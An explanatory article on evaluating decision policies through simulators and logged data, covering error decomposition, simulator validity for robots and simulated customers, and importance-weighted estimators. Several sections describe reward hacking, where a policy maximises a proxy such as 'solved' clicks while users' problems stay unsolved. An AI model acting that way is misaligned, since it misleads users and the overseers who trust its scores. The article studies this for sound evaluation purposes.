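# Evaluating a policy by simulation or from logged data: what each can establish about the objective of a deployed system

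## Policies, rewards and the value of a policy in use

Policy evaluation means estimating how well a decision-making system performs, usually before anyone relies on it. Such systems make the same kind of choice repeatedly: a news site picks an article for each visitor, an advertiser's software bids for each slot, a chat assistant writes a reply to each message. The direct way to evaluate a new system is a live trial (an A/B test, or bucket test), in which it serves a fraction of real users. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010), a paper from Yahoo, lists the drawbacks of live trials: they take substantial engineering, they can worsen the service for the users in them, and they are hard to repeat because online measurements vary so much over time.

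Researchers can evaluate a new system without a live trial by running it in a simulated world or by reusing records of what an earlier system did in the real one. Both methods estimate a measured quantity, such as clicks. How well the system will score on that quantity is a separate question from whether a good score means it will do what people want in use. The two questions are easy to confuse without some vocabulary.

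### Policy, environment, reward, value

A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each situation. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from numerical feedback, but it also applies to hand-written rules. A language model answering prompts is a policy too, where the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply.

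The environment is whatever the policy acts on. To specify it, a researcher states which situations can occur, how likely each is at the start, and with what probability each action leads from one situation to the next. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation. The value of a policy π, written J(π, R), is the average total reward that π earns in a given environment under R. When a task has many steps, researchers often multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

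J(π, R) takes the reward function R as a separate argument because the same policy in the same environment can have a different value under each reward function. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) builds its theory on this separation, specifying the environment without a reward function and then comparing different reward functions in it. The paper also writes J(π, R) as the sum, over all pairs of situation and action, of occupancy times reward. The occupancy of a pair is how often the policy visits it on average, with later visits discounted.

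### A help service with three replies

An imaginary help service answers each request with one of three stock replies, A, B or C. Each session consists of one request and one reply. The literature calls such one-step problems contextual bandits. After the reply, the user may click a button marked "solved", and the service stores a 1 for a click and a 0 otherwise. The service does not store whether the user's problem was actually solved.

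| Reply | How often the current policy sends it | Average of "user clicks solved" | Average of "problem really solved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 10% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| C | never | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Reply C might be a message that the fault will clear within a day, with a request to press "solved" in the meantime. Most users press it, but the fault does not clear for most of them.

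With one step per session, the occupancy is the probability of each reply. The value of the current policy is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.60 + 0 × 0.95 = 0.51 when scored by clicks, and 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.55 + 0 × 0.10 = 0.505 when scored by solved problems. These values differ by only half a percentage point, but for the policy that always sends C, the same two reward functions give 0.95 and 0.10. An operator who somehow learned both values for the current policy alone might well conclude that clicks are a good measure of success.

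### What people want and what the log holds

The intended objective, R*, is the reward function that expresses what people want from the system. Papers often call it the true reward. In the help service, R* is "problem really solved". A system can seldom record R*, so builders train and score on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in. The recorded reward is the outcome stored in a log, and it is usually a proxy. At Yahoo, for example, the log of each visit held some information about the user, the article displayed, and whether the user clicked. Li and colleagues set the payoff at 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so an article's expected payoff is its click-through rate, which does not measure whether readers were glad to have read it.

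Reward hacking is scoring well on a proxy reward while doing badly on the intended objective. The always-C policy is a small case of it. A better-known one, which Skalse and colleagues retell, is a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting "powerups" instead of following the track. They also give a human example, universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look more selective. Recent work on large models uses the term in much the same way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, ties it to Goodhart's law, the observation that an imperfect measure breaks down under strong pressure to optimise it. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes a policy that exploits loopholes in the proxy instead of solving the task as the true reward would measure it, and notes that the true reward is often unavailable.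 This is the practical difficulty for the help service, which counts clicks because it cannot record whether a problem was really solved.

This can happen even if the system isn't trying to cheat. A developer who tries many policies and keeps the one that earns the most clicks will arrive at always-C by ordinary search, as long as C is among the candidates.

The deployed objective, J_use(π, R*), is the intended objective averaged over the people, situations and time span that the system meets in real use after release. Its value can change when any of these change. If the help service launches a new product and begins to receive requests about it that none of the stock replies handles well, the deployed objective falls, even though neither the policy nor R* has changed. The deployed objective also depends on whose use is counted. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety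 Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimate how often OpenAI's language models misbehave in ChatGPT traffic. They exclude business accounts, programmatic access and conversations with file attachments, among other things, so they describe their rates as most representative of the remaining traffic.

### Two ways to estimate a value before release

The first method is simulation. Someone writes a program that imitates the environment, or fits one to data. For the help service, the program simulates users who bring requests and click or do not click. The evaluator runs the candidate policy in this program for as many sessions as they like and uses the average reward as the estimate. Kiyohara, Kawakami and Saito (2021), in *Accelerating Offline Reinforcement Learning Application in Real-Time Bidding and Recommendation*, argue for simulation because it is safe and reproducible. A poor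 policy harms nobody in a simulator, other researchers can rerun the experiment, and the policy's value in the simulated environment can be found by direct calculation or by running the policy. The drawback is what they call the simulation gap. The builder has to approximate how real users respond, so some modelling bias is inevitable.

The second method, off-policy evaluation, estimates the value of one policy, the target policy, from data collected under another, the logging policy (some papers call these the "evaluation policy" and the "behaviour policy"). Each record holds a situation, the action taken and the recorded reward. The evaluator reweights the records so that actions the target policy favours count for more, which can work only if the logging policy sometimes does whatever the target policy would do. The help service's log can therefore support an estimate for "always send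 B", since a tenth of the sessions used B, but it contains no data on C. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) reports that firms use the method to screen candidate policies before live testing, and that its accuracy can vary dramatically with the choice of logging policy.

Agarwal and Kakade's lecture notes, *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* (2019), explain that an estimate from logged data describes what would have happened if the target policy had been acting when the data were collected. It is a forecast only if the mix of situations and the way rewards follow from actions stay the same afterwards.

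### Three parts of the error

Let E be the world in which the evaluation takes place. For simulation, E is the simulator. For off-policy evaluation, it is the real world as it was during the logging period. Let R be the reward that the evaluator can measure. The distance from the estimate to the deployed objective then splits into three terms:

J_use(π, R*) − estimate = [J_use(π, R*) − J_use(π, R)] + [J_use(π, R) − J_E(π, R)] + [J_E(π, R) − estimate]

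The first bracket is the objective gap, which comes from scoring with the wrong reward. The second is the environment gap, which comes from scoring in the wrong environment. The third is the estimation error, the difference between the evaluator's estimate and the policy's actual value in E under R. The identity holds for any policy and any E because the middle quantities cancel, but all the rewards must be on one scale. Clicks and solved problems both run from 0 to 1 per session, so they can be subtracted directly. Minutes of viewing and degrees of satisfaction would need a conversion first.

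The policy "always send B" illustrates these terms. Suppose the operator builds a simulator in which users click "solved" after B with probability 0.70, while real users do so with probability 0.60. The reward is one point per click in both cases, so the difference comes only from the users. A run of 1,000 simulated sessions happens to give 720 clicks, so the estimate is 0.72. The deployed objective is 0.55, which is 0.17 lower. The difference of −0.17 is the sum of the objective gap (0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05), the environment gap (0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10) and the estimation error (0.70 − 0.72 = −0.02). A longer run would remove only the estimation error.

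The terms can also have opposite signs and cancel. If the simulated users had clicked slightly too rarely after B, with probability 0.55, a long simulation would have returned 0.55, which is the deployed objective. So agreement between an estimate and a later result does not by itself show that each term was small.

The objective gap also depends on the policy. It is −0.005 for the help service's current policy, −0.05 for always-B and −0.85 for always-C. A proxy that tracks the intended objective closely under the old policy can fail badly under the new policy being evaluated.

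Simulation can make the estimation error as small as the evaluator wants, given enough runs, while the environment gap depends on how good the simulator is. Off-policy evaluation uses data from real users, which keeps the environment gap small as long as the world has not changed since the logging period, and its technical work focuses on the estimation error. Neither method closes the objective gap unless somebody supplies R*. In a known environment, the makers of the simulated world fix both its dynamics and its intended objective, so they can compute J_E(π, R*) − J_E(π, R) for any policy. This difference is the objective gap inside E, which need not match the gap in use, because simulated users may click, and may stay stuck, at different rates from real ones.

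Earlier theoretical work on learned simulators makes similar splits. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) already treats it as typical for error bounds to separate reward error from dynamics error, dynamics being the rules by which situations follow one another. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) consider policies trained entirely inside a learned model of the world. Under certain smoothness conditions, they bound the difference between a policy's value in the true world and in the model by a sum of two terms. The reward term is the worst single-step reward error divided by 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward model that is off by at most 0.01 per step can shift the total by at most 0.1. The dynamics term is the worst single-step prediction error times a coefficient that grows with how sensitive the dynamics, the reward and the policy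 are to small changes. The bound held in all 525 configurations they tested, but at the median it was about 65 times larger than the actual difference. Such a bound separates the two sources of error but is a poor guide to their size. It also adds up magnitudes, whereas the identity keeps the signs and so allows errors to cancel.

Epidemiologists face a related problem when they apply a treatment effect from a study population to another group of patients. *Standardizing to specific target populations in distributed networks and multisite pharmacoepidemiologic studies* describes "target validity" as the combination of internal validity within the study and external validity for a given target. Roughly, internal validity limits the estimation error, and external validity limits the environment gap.

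Williams and colleagues make a comparable division for language models. They take conversations from an earlier model's deployment, have the unreleased model write the next reply, and count misbehaviour in the replies using automated graders, which they say may be imperfect. They split the forecast error into a part from using the earlier model's conversations and a part from differences between their test set-up and the live product, and they note that the two can partly cancel. After release they run the same graders on live traffic. A close match between the two sets of counts is evidence about the second and third terms of the identity, but not about the first, because any misbehaviour that the graders overlook is missing from both.

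## Running a policy in a simulated environment

### Averaging over runs

The Monte Carlo method averages a policy's total reward over many simulated runs. Each run involves chance, so two batches of runs give slightly different averages. The standard error measures this variation and equals the standard deviation of a single run's total divided by the square root of the number of runs.

Suppose a simulator reproduces the help service's table exactly, and the evaluator scores the policy "always send B" by whether each session solves the problem. Each session scores 1 with probability 0.55 and 0 otherwise, so the standard deviation of one session's score is √(0.55 × 0.45), or about 0.50. With 1,000 sessions, the standard error of the average is about 0.016, and the average falls within about 0.03 of 0.55 in 95% of such batches. Halving the standard error requires four times as many sessions.

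Rare failures take far more sessions to measure than common ones. If a policy does something harmful in one session out of 10,000, a batch of 1,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of containing no harmful sessions. A million sessions would contain about 100, give or take 10, which is enough to estimate the rate to within a tenth of its value.

The main attraction of simulation is that it can run many more trials than is practical on hardware. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, note that most robotics studies report success rates from only 20 to 40 hardware trials, typically. At a true success rate of 50%, 20 trials leave a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a real difference of ten points between two policies would be hard to distinguish from chance. A simulator can also give both policies the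 same starting situations and random draws, which usually makes the comparison more precise.

The square-root rule applies only to the estimation error. In the earlier simulator, where users click too often after reply B, running a million sessions would bring the standard error below 0.001, but the forecast of real clicks would still be 0.10 too high. The confidence interval around a simulated score is for the policy's value in the simulator, so even a narrow interval can miss the policy's value with real users.

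### Stipulated worlds and models of real systems

Some simulated worlds do not represent anything else. A program that implements the rules of chess does not approximate chess, and a researcher who invents a small grid world decides its rules and rewards. In a stipulated world like these, the rules determine a policy's value, and the evaluator can compute it or approximate it as closely as the number of runs allows. There is no environment gap as long as the claim is about that world. Even a bug in a simulator of the Atari game Riverraid is as much a part of the learner's environment as the rules the programmers intended.

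Other simulators model a real system, such as a robot arm in a kitchen or the customers of a shop. A score in one of these is a prediction about the real system, and the prediction can be wrong. Kiyohara and colleagues recommend that researchers use such a simulator for broad comparisons, including tests of deliberately poor policies that no firm would show to its customers, and to discard candidates likely to do badly. They recommend then checking the remaining candidates in a limited live experiment.

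The same simulator can be used to make a claim about the simulated world or a prediction about the real one. τ-bench tests customer-service agents by having a language model play the customer of an imaginary airline or shop, while the agent looks things up and makes changes in a database. If an agent completes 70% of the tasks with this simulated customer, that result describes the simulated world, and it is a prediction to say that the agent would do as well with human customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that success with a simulated user shows that an agent can cope with how that simulator shares information and reacts to mistakes, but does not show that it can do the same with people.

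### How small errors in a simulator add up

Small errors in each simulated step may add up to a large error in the total over many steps. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds that error. The version here is the one that *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) takes as its starting point.

Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, with discount factor γ. The largest possible value is then 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. V(s) is the policy's value in the real system when it starts in situation s, and V̂(s) is its value in the simulator. Over all situations and actions, ε_R is the simulator's largest error in expected reward, and ε_P is its largest L1 error in transition probabilities. The L1 error for one situation and action is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of each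 possible next situation. For example, if the next situation is certain in reality but the simulator gives it a probability of 0.9995 and assigns the other 0.0005 elsewhere, the L1 error is 0.001.

The value of a situation is the expected reward now plus γ times the average value of the next situation. With the policy's choice of action already averaged in, this gives one equation for each world:

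V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = R̂(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′)

Subtracting one from the other and rearranging leaves three terms:

V(s) − V̂(s) = [R(s) − R̂(s)] + γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V̂(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The reward term is at most ε_R. In the middle term, an L1 error of ε_P means that the simulator has moved a share ε_P/2 of the probability from some next situations to others. Moving all of it could change the value by at most 1/(1 − γ), so this term is at most γε_P/(2(1 − γ)). The last term is the same gap one step later. If D is the largest gap for any starting situation, the last term is at most γD. Therefore

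D ≤ ε_R + γε_P/(2(1 − γ)) + γD

and solving for D gives the lemma:

D ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_P/(2(1 − γ)²)

The transition term contains the factor 1/(1 − γ) twice, once because an error in the simulator's transitions can recur at every step, and once because each error affects all later rewards.

With γ = 0.99, ε_P = 0.001 and a perfect reward function, the bound is 4.95 on a scale from 0 to 100. Lobel and Parr show that the worst case is slightly smaller, about 4.7 here, and construct two worlds whose values differ by that amount. In one, the policy stays forever in a situation with a reward of 1 per step, for a value of 100. In the other, it has a 1 in 2,000 chance at each step of entering a situation with no reward from then on. A modeller could easily miss such a rare event, yet it lowers the policy's value to 95.3.

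For larger values of ε_P, the standard lemma greatly overstates the worst-case error. At ε_P = 0.02 it allows an error of 99 points out of 100, while Lobel and Parr's exact formula gives about 50. The standard proof adds more misplaced probability at every step, and the sum soon exceeds 1, which is impossible for a total probability.

Both bounds use the worst error anywhere, but in the derivation, errors enter only through the situations that the policy reaches. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) writes the gap in value as a discounted sum of one-step errors along the policy's path in the real system. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a bound that averages the transition error over the situations and actions that the policy visits in the simulator. In both cases, the simulator's accuracy depends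 on the policy. If the help service fitted simulated users to its log, they might respond realistically to replies A and B but quite wrongly to C, which does not appear in the log. Checks with the current policy would not reveal the problem.

### Why the best simulated score is usually too high

The lemma applies to one fixed policy, but developers mostly use simulators to choose among policies or to train them, and this selection introduces a bias. Lobel and Parr show that a policy that is optimal in the simulator can fall short of the best policy in the real environment by up to twice the bound, because the simulator may both underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the one selected. In the example above, the loss could reach about 9.4 points out of 100.

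The upward bias in the winning policy's score grows with the number of candidates. Suppose a developer compares 100 equally good policies, and the simulator's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the apparent winner's score is about 0.125 too high. With 10 candidates the excess would be about 0.08, and with 1,000 about 0.16. More runs per policy would not help, because every run repeats the simulator's errors.

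Selection can still be worthwhile. If the 100 policies also differ in true value, with the same standard deviation of 0.05, the winner scores on average about 0.18 above the group mean. Half of that lead is real and half is simulator error, so the developer has found a better policy than average but overestimates its value.

A learning algorithm searches for high simulated reward much more thoroughly than a developer choosing from a list of policies, because it keeps adjusting the policy in whatever direction raises that reward. If the simulator overstates the reward available in some states, training will tend to make the policy visit those states more often, so the simulator's errors can no longer be treated as independent and random. This looks like reward hacking, but it can happen even when the reward function expresses exactly what people want, because the simulated dynamics may be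 wrong.

Research on robot learning has documented poor behaviour that scored well in simulation. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a simulator built from a video model, which generates footage of what a robot's movements would lead to, and a separate reward model scores that footage. A grasp that looks successful in the generated video can turn out to be unstable or cause a collision when the robot executes the same movements. The study compared generated videos with executions of the same movements, mostly in LIBERO, a set of robot tasks that runs in a physics simulator. In 384 test situations with five candidate movements each, the highest-scoring candidate was the best one when executed 33% of the time. A reward model given recordings of the executions instead picked the best candidate 51% of the time. The generated footage added little, since a reward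 model given only the starting image still picked the best candidate 30% of the time, compared with 33% using the footage.

Kong and colleagues then trained a second model to recognise candidates with high predicted scores and poor executions. When they used it to veto such candidates, the robot policy trained on the remaining ones succeeded in 76.25% of trials, 1.47 percentage points more than without the veto. Trusting the simulator without the veto therefore lowered the success rate only slightly, but the simulator was choosing among just five fixed candidates, mostly ones that an existing policy had produced. A learner that could search freely for movements that look good on generated video could find many more of the simulator's errors.

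### Robot simulators compared with hardware

Badithela and colleagues trace errors in robot simulators to mismatched lighting and textures, inaccurate contact physics, and wrong values for quantities such as friction. Lighting alone can change the result of an evaluation. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies under severe changes in simulated lighting. On a task where the robot must grasp a particular part of an object, the best policy's success rate fell from 80% to 15%. On another task, two policies scored 85% and 79% in normal light, but under the severe change one still reached 83% while the other dropped to 11%. A simulator with the wrong lighting could therefore misrank these two policies even if its physics were perfect.

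Researchers test whether a simulator's scores can be trusted by running several policies both in the simulator and on real robots. They usually report the ordinary (Pearson) correlation r between the two sets of scores and the rank correlation ρ, which depends only on the order of the policies. Many also report the mean maximum rank violation. To calculate it, they find, for each policy, the largest difference in real performance between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and then average these differences. Misordering two policies that perform almost equally well on real robots therefore adds little to the statistic.

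Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, built simulated copies of six real scenes from short video scans. They ran each policy 20 times per scene on hardware and 50 times in simulation. The correlation between simulated and hardware results averaged 0.9, and was 0.81 in the worst scene. They also tried using LIBERO to predict hardware performance, with 4,500 simulated runs per policy. That many runs made the estimation error negligible, but nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, while their hardware performance ranged from good to poor. The LIBERO scores were therefore almost useless for telling the policies apart.

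Good agreement in the scanned scenes depended on briefly training each policy on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes before the simulated test. Jain and colleagues did this so that the policy would adapt to the simulator's visual appearance. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately, and too much of it lowered the correlation again. The simulated score is therefore for an adapted version of the policy. The scenes also contained only rigid objects, and Jain and colleagues write that current simulators do not handle soft objects or complex contact well.

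A broader comparison produced results less favorable to simulation. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tests five policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers ran them on nine tabletop tasks in three existing simulators and on a real robot, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. They varied the visual conditions, the layout of objects, the wording of instructions and the objects themselves. The rank correlations with the real robot were as follows:

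| Simulator | Visual changes | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena reproduced the real ranking perfectly when the wording of instructions changed, but its ranking had no relation to the real one when the visual conditions changed. A developer who had validated it only on instructions would have trusted it too much. Light fine-tuning of the policies in REALM raised REALM's average from 0.70 to 0.875, in line with the experience of Jain and colleagues.

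Rank correlations across five policies are imprecise. Of the 120 possible orders of five policies, 14 have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with any given order, so a simulator that ranked them at random would do that well about one time in nine. The ranking from real runs is also uncertain. Five real runs on each of nine tasks make 45 runs per policy and type of change, which leaves a standard error of up to 0.07 on each success rate, so even a perfect simulator would sometimes produce a different ranking.

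*H2RBench* (2026), another comparison of simulated and real robots, tests only four methods per task. Because rank statistics on four items are unstable, it pools 16 combinations of method and task. However, if some tasks are easy both in the simulator and in reality and others are hard in both, the pooled correlation will be high even when the simulator misorders the methods within each task. *H2RBench* also reports rank violations for each task, which would reveal such misordering. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checks its simulated benchmark against reality on only one task with three policies, two of which succeeded in both settings and one of which failed in both. The paper explains that it is very hard to match real scenes accurately to its simulated ones, which is the usual reason such checks stay small.

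Video models, an alternative to hand-built physics, have improved quickly. Jain and colleagues found in 2025 that the open model they tried often generated false outcomes when the robot touched an object, and that it clearly misranked policies. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports much better results for a newer model. The model generated episodes from the opening images of trials in RoboArena, a public comparison of policies on real robots, and a language model scored the episodes. Across eight policies, the results had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard and a rank correlation of 0.970. Agreement improved with more trials. The comparison took 100 hours of high-end processor time, which costs little compared with the hardware trials it simulates.

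None of these statistics measures the environment gap directly. If a simulator lowered every policy's success rate by 0.2, both correlations would still be exactly 1. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports a mild example, in which policies run from 20 matched starting positions per task showed strong correlations on all four tasks, but the simulated scores were biased. Its developers acknowledge the bias and argue that the simulator is still useful because a policy that does much better in it will probably do better in reality. That is a fair defence for choosing between policies, but someone who needs to know whether a robot will succeed 95% of the time has to correct the scores with real trials. The 20 starting positions also came from the range of situations the simulator was trained on, where it should perform best.

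### Simulated users compared with people

Testing a conversational system in simulation requires a simulated person, usually played by a language model. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) first tested how much the choice of language model matters. It ran the same agent on the 115 retail tasks of τ-bench and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with one simulated customer and 75.9% with another. A gap of 8.9 percentage points between two agents would look like a clear difference in quality.

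They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most groups, to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. The tasks covered six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time overall. It succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. Selection may explain part of this pattern. An agent that can complete a task 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing it five times in a row, so the tasks it failed in all five runs include some that it can sometimes complete.

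Averages can conceal such errors. The six difficulty levels average 50% by design, and the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English. At individual levels, however, the simulated and human figures differed by 11.7 percentage points on average, but the errors on easier and harder tasks cancelled out. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent succeeded 39.4% of the time and the average error was 20.3 points. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rate was 52.1% for the first group and 33.4% for the second. A single simulated customer cannot represent both groups, so an operator who relied on one would have no warning that the service works worse for some people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

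Zhou and colleagues ran a larger comparison, testing one agent on all 165 airline and retail tasks with 451 people and 31 language models playing the customer. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Some of that gap is probably luck, because 77.8% is the highest of many figures. The more solid finding is that the agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

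The transcripts suggest why. GPT-4o, one of the simulated customers, wrote short messages in 1% of its turns and was polite in 49%, compared with 29% and 15% for people. Simulated customers also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at once, while people started with a vague request and left the agent to ask for details. The error ran in the opposite direction for four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation. Agents succeeded less often with these models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following the role-play instructions. If they are right, a simulated customer could produce roughly the right success rate by being confused where a person would be terse.

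More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, and instructions to behave more like people gave mixed results. In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues used their findings to rewrite the prompt of one simulated customer. Some of its habits became more like those of human customers, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its errors in predicting the agent's success rate grew. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower instruction to limit politeness, which reduced the error for some of the groups that the simulation had represented worst.

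The scoring rule remains flawed even when people replace the simulated customers. τ-bench scores a conversation 1 if the database ends up in the expected state and 0 otherwise. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study judged 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of those that scored 1 to be failures or only partial successes. This disagreement is a form of objective gap, and it would remain even if the customer were simulated perfectly.

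The human participants in both studies were also playing a role. They followed a written description of a customer's wishes and had nothing at stake. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and traced 62% of the failures with people to the user, compared with 40% of those with simulated customers. Some participants may have misread their instructions, a mistake real customers wouldn't make because they act on their own wishes.

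## Estimating a policy's value from logged decisions

Unlike a simulator, a log contains real users' responses, but only to the replies the service sent. The evaluator wants to know the average reward under a target policy that would often have sent different replies. Off-policy evaluation estimates this with a weighted average over the log, whose expected value equals the target policy's average reward if certain assumptions hold.

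### The assumptions and the derivation

Let x be the situation and a the action. The logging policy takes a with probability μ(a|x), and the target policy with probability π(a|x). Let r(a) be the reward that would follow if the system took a. Each record contains r(a) only for the action the system took.

The first assumption, consistency, is that the recorded reward is r(a) for the logged action a, and that the action would have produced the same reward if the target policy had chosen it. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* calls this reasonable for a home page with a single recommendation, but says it may fail when a page shows several items or when users influence one another.

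The second assumption is that nothing unrecorded affects both the action and the reward. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) states this as a requirement that the logged action depend only on the recorded situation and independent randomness. In medicine, this means the data must include all the information clinicians used to choose a treatment. If a computer chose each action at random with probabilities that depend only on x, the assumption holds by construction.

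Coverage requires μ(a|x) > 0 wherever π(a|x) > 0. The evaluator must also know the logging probabilities or be able to estimate them well. The estimate can serve as a forecast only if the population and the way rewards follow from actions stay the same after the logging period. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it uses historical logs to plan an experiment.

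Write p(x) for the probability of situation x, and w(x, a) = π(a|x)/μ(a|x) for the importance weight. The value of the target policy then becomes an average over the log in four steps:

J(π, R) = Σ_x p(x) Σ_a π(a|x) E[r(a) | x]

= Σ_x p(x) Σ_a π(a|x) E[r(a) | x, logged a]

= Σ_x p(x) Σ_a π(a|x) E[r | x, logged a]

= Σ_x p(x) Σ_a μ(a|x) w(x, a) E[r | x, logged a]

= E_log[w(x, a) r]

The first line defines the value for a one-step problem. The second restricts attention to records where the logging policy took action a, which leaves the expected reward unchanged if, within each situation, the choice of action was unrelated to the rewards that would have followed. The third uses consistency to replace r(a) with the recorded reward r. The fourth multiplies and divides by μ(a|x), which coverage guarantees is nonzero wherever π(a|x) is positive. The result is the expected value of weight times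 reward over the log, which an evaluator who knows the weights can estimate by averaging.

Importance weights correct for a logging policy that sends a reply more often for some kinds of request than for others. Suppose, in a variation on the help service, that half the requests are easy and half are hard, and that users click "solved" after reply B with probability 0.8 for easy requests and 0.4 for hard ones. A policy that always sends B would have a value of 0.60. If the logging policy sends B for 18% of easy requests and 2% of hard ones, nine tenths of the B records are for easy requests, and the plain average over all B records is expected to be 0.76. The importance weights are 1/0.18, or about 5.6, for an easy request answered with B, and 1/0.02 = 50 for a hard one. With these weights, easy and hard requests count equally again, and the expected estimate is 0.60. The correction works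 only if the log records which requests were easy.

Errors in the logging probabilities cause errors in the estimate. If the service sent B at random 10% of the time but the evaluator believes it was 15%, the weight is 6.7 instead of 10, and the expected estimate for always-B falls from 0.60 to 0.40. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) had to reconstruct the probabilities with which a language-model health coach chose its tools and reply style. The fitted probabilities had a calibration error (the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency) of 0.157 for tools and 0.050 for style. The pilot had only 23 sessions, so the value estimates would have been rough even with exact probabilities.

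### Importance weighting and its variance

The simplest estimator averages weight times reward over the n records:

V̂_IW = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ

In the original help service, where the current policy sends B 10% of the time, each B record has weight 1/0.1 = 10 for the target policy "always send B", and each A record has weight 0. A record therefore contributes 10 if the service sent B and the user clicked, which has probability 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.06, and 0 otherwise. The expected contribution is 10 × 0.06 = 0.60, which is the target policy's true value. The variance of a contribution is 0.06 × 10² − 0.60² = 5.64, so with 1,000 records the standard error of the estimate is √(5.64/1,000), or about 0.075.

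Running always-B directly would give a variance of 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 per session and a standard error of about 0.015. Matching that precision from the log would therefore take about 23 times as much data, the ratio of the two variances (5.64/0.24).

Agarwal and Kakade split this variance into two parts. The first comes from noise in the rewards, multiplied by the squared weights, and here it is 0.1 × 10² × 0.24 = 2.4. The second, 3.24, comes from chance variation in which situations and actions the log contains. A log of 1,000 records would contain 100 B records on average but might easily contain 112. If 67 of those led to clicks, the importance-weighted estimate is 10 × 67/1,000 = 0.67, although the click rate after B was 67/112, or just under 0.60.

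The self-normalised estimator removes most of this second part by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

V̂_SN = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

For always-B, the self-normalised estimate is the click rate among B records. Its standard error with 1,000 records is about 0.049, and it always lies within the range of the observed rewards, but it has a slight bias that disappears as the log grows. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes a related calculation at Pinterest, which averages outcomes over the records where the candidate policy would have taken the logged action. That average equals the self-normalised estimate if the logging policy chose all actions with equal probability; otherwise, the records need to be weighted.

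The effective sample size expresses the loss of precision as a number of records:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

With 100 B records of weight 10 among 1,000, the effective sample size is 1,000²/10,000 = 100. In the variation with easy and hard requests, it falls to about 36 because a few hard requests have weights of 50. It can be far lower in practice. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which evaluates treatment policies learned from a registry of 129,000 stroke patients, reports an effective sample size of 0.21%. This was 1/48 of the study's threshold, so the study used a fitted value model instead of importance weighting.

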